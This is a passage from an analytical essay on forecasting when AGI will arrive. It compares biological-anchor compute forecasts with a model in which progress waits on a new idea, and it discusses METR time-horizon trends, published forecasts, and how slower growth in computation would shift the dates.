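In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy argued that the biological anchors model gives a soft upper limit on the date rather than a specific date, because by the time anyone can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, somebody will have done it that way or found a cheaper way. Cotra had made a similar argument in the original report. She expected the model to be too optimistic about the first few years, when shortages of data or testing might hold AI back even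 if the computation was affordable, and too pessimistic in the long run, because researchers would probably have found another route.

An upper limit of this kind exists only if the brute-force route works, and Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed about whether that route is missing an idea. Yudkowsky suspected that it did not work, and guessed that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain would level off at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to the existing designs was a strong candidate.

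Karnofsky has done better on this point so far. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that scaling laws have mostly held and that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning, though it counts the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 as a real change of pace. Systems are now far better than GPT-4, but they use training methods that Yudkowsky's guess excluded, so nobody has tested his exact guess. Yudkowsky may turn out to be closer on the date. He expected AGI well before 2050, either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because researchers would replace it. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* mentions that he had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

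### Waiting for an idea

If AGI needs a discovery, the simplest forecast gives that discovery some probability h each year. The probability that it has happened within n years is

1 − (1 − h)^n.

This forecast depends on h, the annual chance of a discovery, and not on hardware trends. If h is 5%, the cumulative chance of a discovery reaches 10% in about two years, 50% in 13.5 years and 90% in 45 years. Counting from late 2026, the range from 10% to 90% runs from 2028 to about 2071. If h is 2%, the cumulative chance reaches 50% in 34 years and 90% in 114 years.

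The hard part is choosing h. One could estimate it by counting past changes of method. AlexNet in 2012, the transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024 make three in thirteen years, or about one every four years. If the next change of that size supplies what is missing, AGI may be close. If three more are needed and they arrive at the same average pace, the expected wait is thirteen years. If the missing idea is of a rarer kind, such as the learning algorithm that Byrnes attributes to the brain, we can't estimate from this count how often such ideas arrive.

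Uncertainty about h, the annual chance of a discovery, widens the distribution further. Suppose a forecaster thinks h is equally likely to be 2% or 20%. The probability of ten years without a discovery is 82% at the lower rate and 11% at the higher one, so after such a decade the forecaster should be 88% confident that the lower rate was right. The expected date would then move further away as time passed, which partly explains why AGI can seem to stay a few decades off even when forecasters reason correctly.

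Experts don't seem good at judging when a discovery is near. Yudkowsky notes that people had foreseen aeroplanes and nuclear weapons in general terms, but some still thought they were 50 years away when they were two years away. Others had expected them decades too early.

The two methods also produce curves of different shapes. With a constant h, the time until the probability reaches 10% is always about 15% of the time until it reaches 50%. In Cotra's 2020 forecast, the 10% date was 2031 and the median was 2052, so that ratio was 34%. The ratio is higher because computation had to grow for some years before most of the anchors were within reach, whereas a discovery could come at any time.

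### Combining the two views

A forecaster who is unsure which view is right can give some weight to each. The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose there is a 0.9 probability that enough computation will be available by the end of 2030 and a 0.3 probability that someone will have found a needed idea by then, which corresponds to an h of about 8% a year. If the two are independent, the probability of AGI by 2030 is

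- 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 if an idea is needed
- 0.9 if no idea is needed
- (0.27 + 0.9)/2 ≈ 0.59 for someone who thinks both equally likely.

Two people can therefore agree about chips, spending and the rate of discovery and still give forecasts that differ by 63 percentage points. Better measurements of hardware trends would do little to narrow this gap. Raising the probability of sufficient computation from 0.9 to 1 adds only three points to the first forecast and ten to the second.

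It is questionable to assume that computation and ideas are independent, because researchers need computation to run the experiments that help them find and test ideas. In this example, the assumption hardly matters. The probability of having both can't exceed 0.3, the probability of having the idea, so the strongest possible link would only raise the estimate from 0.27 to 0.3. The assumption matters much more when computation is less certain. If the probability of sufficient computation is 0.5, independence gives 0.15, while a strong link could give as much as 0.3.

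### Current forecasts

The most widely used trend today is the growth of METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, although METR lowered some recent measurements by up to 20% in March. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026).

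In spring 2026 METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. Going from 16 hours to a working month, about 167 hours, takes 3.4 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, systems would complete month-long tasks half the time by about spring 2027, or by spring 2028 at the older rate of one doubling every seven months. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so it can no longer show clearly whether the trend is continuing.

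Higher reliability will take longer. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolated a 170-day doubling time and found that systems would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. Its author was not very confident, partly because growth in computation would probably begin to slow around then. Redwood Research's later post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), predicts faster progress in 2026 than in 2025, but its evidence is about software engineering tasks whose results are easy to check. METR's tasks have a similar limitation, and nobody knows how well success at them predicts learning on the job for a year or choosing a worthwhile research question. Using the trend to forecast when AGI will arrive therefore assumes that no idea is missing, or that researchers will find any missing ideas at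 the pace of the past few years.

Forecasts also differ in what they count as human-level AI. Metaculus, a website that combines users' forecasts, has separate questions for a weaker and a stronger kind of general AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports forecasts from a panel of experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), from AI Impacts, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The AI Futures Project assesses its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

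| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a fairly short list of tests ("weakly general AI") | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* | AI fully automates coding | 2029 |
| Lifland, in the same post | AI fully automates coding | Early 2030s |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a harder list, which includes assembling a model car | October 2032 |
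| Cotra, 2022 | AI transforms the economy | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 survey | Machines can replace people in every occupation | 2116 |

Wording strongly affected the two AI Impacts answers. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two questions should have similar answers, but the dates are 69 years apart. The survey also predates reasoning models. The 18 years between the Metaculus date of 2032 and the panel's 2050 could come largely from the difference in definitions, since beating nine out of ten professionals in every such occupation is much harder than passing a fixed list of tests.

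The AI Futures Project bases its dates on continued trends and on AI speeding up its own research, so its forecasts come close to assuming that AGI needs no further idea, or that AI systems will find it themselves. In its scenario *AI 2027*, AI automates coding in 2027 and reaches superintelligence soon afterwards. Adjusting the scenario to the pace of progress in 2025 moves these events to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This adjustment is also based on that pace and adds no separate time for a discovery.

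The forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel look more like those of people waiting for something unpredictable. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists by 2100 and, if it does, a median arrival date of 2050. Together these imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), which is also what a discovery with a 2% chance each year would produce. Doubts about regulation, investment or the strict definition would have the same effect, so the forecast does not show that the experts think an idea is missing. The institute has also suggested, based on recent benchmark results, that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

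The AI Impacts survey has a similar shape. Its respondents gave a 10% chance of machines that do every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The wait until the first date was about 17% of the wait until the second, close to the 15% that a constant yearly chance implies. But combining forecasts from researchers who disagree also produces a wide distribution, even if each researcher's own distribution is fairly narrow.

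### If growth in computation slows

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series on AI and computation, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". How much a slowdown would delay AGI depends on whether methods keep improving despite slower growth in computation.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out the case in which they would not. Their model has two parts. A system's time horizon depends on its effective training compute, and methods improve at a rate that depends on experiment compute. If ideas also get harder to find as methods improve, algorithmic progress settles at a growth rate proportional to that of experiment compute. Training and experiments both take a steady share of the total, so the growth rate of the time horizon is

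growth of horizon = c × growth of computation,

where c is a constant. Halving the growth of computation halves the growth of the horizon, because it slows training and the search for better methods together.

Whitfill and colleagues based their dates on OpenAI's projections of its spending on computation up to 2030. These imply growth close to the past trend until about 2028 and slower growth afterwards. With this slowdown, systems would reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

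Whitfill and colleagues tested their model's assumption that, within a family of language models, the logarithm of the time horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. This roughly held for both Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, with the same slope, though the gains levelled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute. The levelling may be partly due to training large and small Llama models on the same amount of text. The researchers don't consider the evidence decisive, and it concerns only the first part of the model. The delays are so long because the model also assumes that research depends on experiment compute and not on labour. That assumption rules out AI systems accelerating progress by doing the research themselves. In a version of the model with human researchers, the delay is shorter if their number keeps growing at the old rate.

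A limit on spending is one likely cause of a slowdown. Computation in the largest training runs has grown about 3.6× a year, while the computation a dollar buys has grown about 1.3×, so the cost of a run has to rise about 2.8× a year to sustain the trend. At that rate, a $1 billion run becomes a $60 billion run in four years and a $160 billion run in five. If companies then stopped increasing their spending, computation would grow only 1.3× a year, about a fifth of the earlier rate on a logarithmic scale. Under the proportional rule, a doubling time of four months would lengthen to about 20 months.

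In Cotra's 2022 forecast, the cumulative probability rose by 3.75 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040 but by only one point a year in the following decade. When a commenter pointed this out, Cotra replied that companies could not keep increasing their spending so fast, and that the chance of reaching the required amount of computation in any given year falls once computation grows more slowly. A computation-based forecast therefore makes AGI especially likely during the present boom and spreads the remaining probability over the decades after it.

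Shortages of power or chips would also limit how much laboratories could run AI systems. Laboratories could move chips from serving customers to research, but AI systems doing research would still have to share those chips with experiments, so the speed-up in Davidson's model would be smaller.

The effect of a deliberate pause depends on what it limits. If governments or companies limited only the largest training runs, researchers could keep testing ideas on small ones. If methods kept improving 3× a year, the same result would take a ninth of the computation after a two-year pause, and progress could jump when the limit ended. This would happen even if methods improve only as fast as experiment compute grows, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, provided the limit didn't apply to experiments. A limit on making chips would slow both training and experiments, and governments could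 enforce it more easily than a limit on ideas, since chip factories cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide.

On the theory view, a slowdown matters much less in the long run, though it still matters if it leaves too little computation to use the idea once somebody has it. Taking the earlier illustration, suppose a slowdown lowers the probability of sufficient computation by 2030 from 0.9 to 0.5:

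| Probability of AGI by 2030 | No idea needed | Idea needed | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation keeps growing | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Slowdown, discovery unaffected | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Slowdown, chance of discovery by 2030 halves | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.29 |

By 2040, even the slower growth might have supplied enough computation. The probability of AGI would then be close to 1 if no new idea is needed. If one is needed, the probability would be about 0.7 with or without the slowdown, provided the yearly chance of discovery stayed at 8%. If Byrnes is right that the missing algorithm would need only a small fraction of the computation used today, a slowdown would not lower the probability of AGI even by 2030, unless it also slowed the search for that algorithm.

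A slowdown in the growth of computation would also provide evidence that the historical record can't. If computation grew half as fast and time horizons kept doubling at the old rate, that would show that better methods don't depend on computation as closely as Whitfill and colleagues assume. If the growth of time horizons slowed proportionally, that would support their model, unless researchers ran short of good ideas at the same time.
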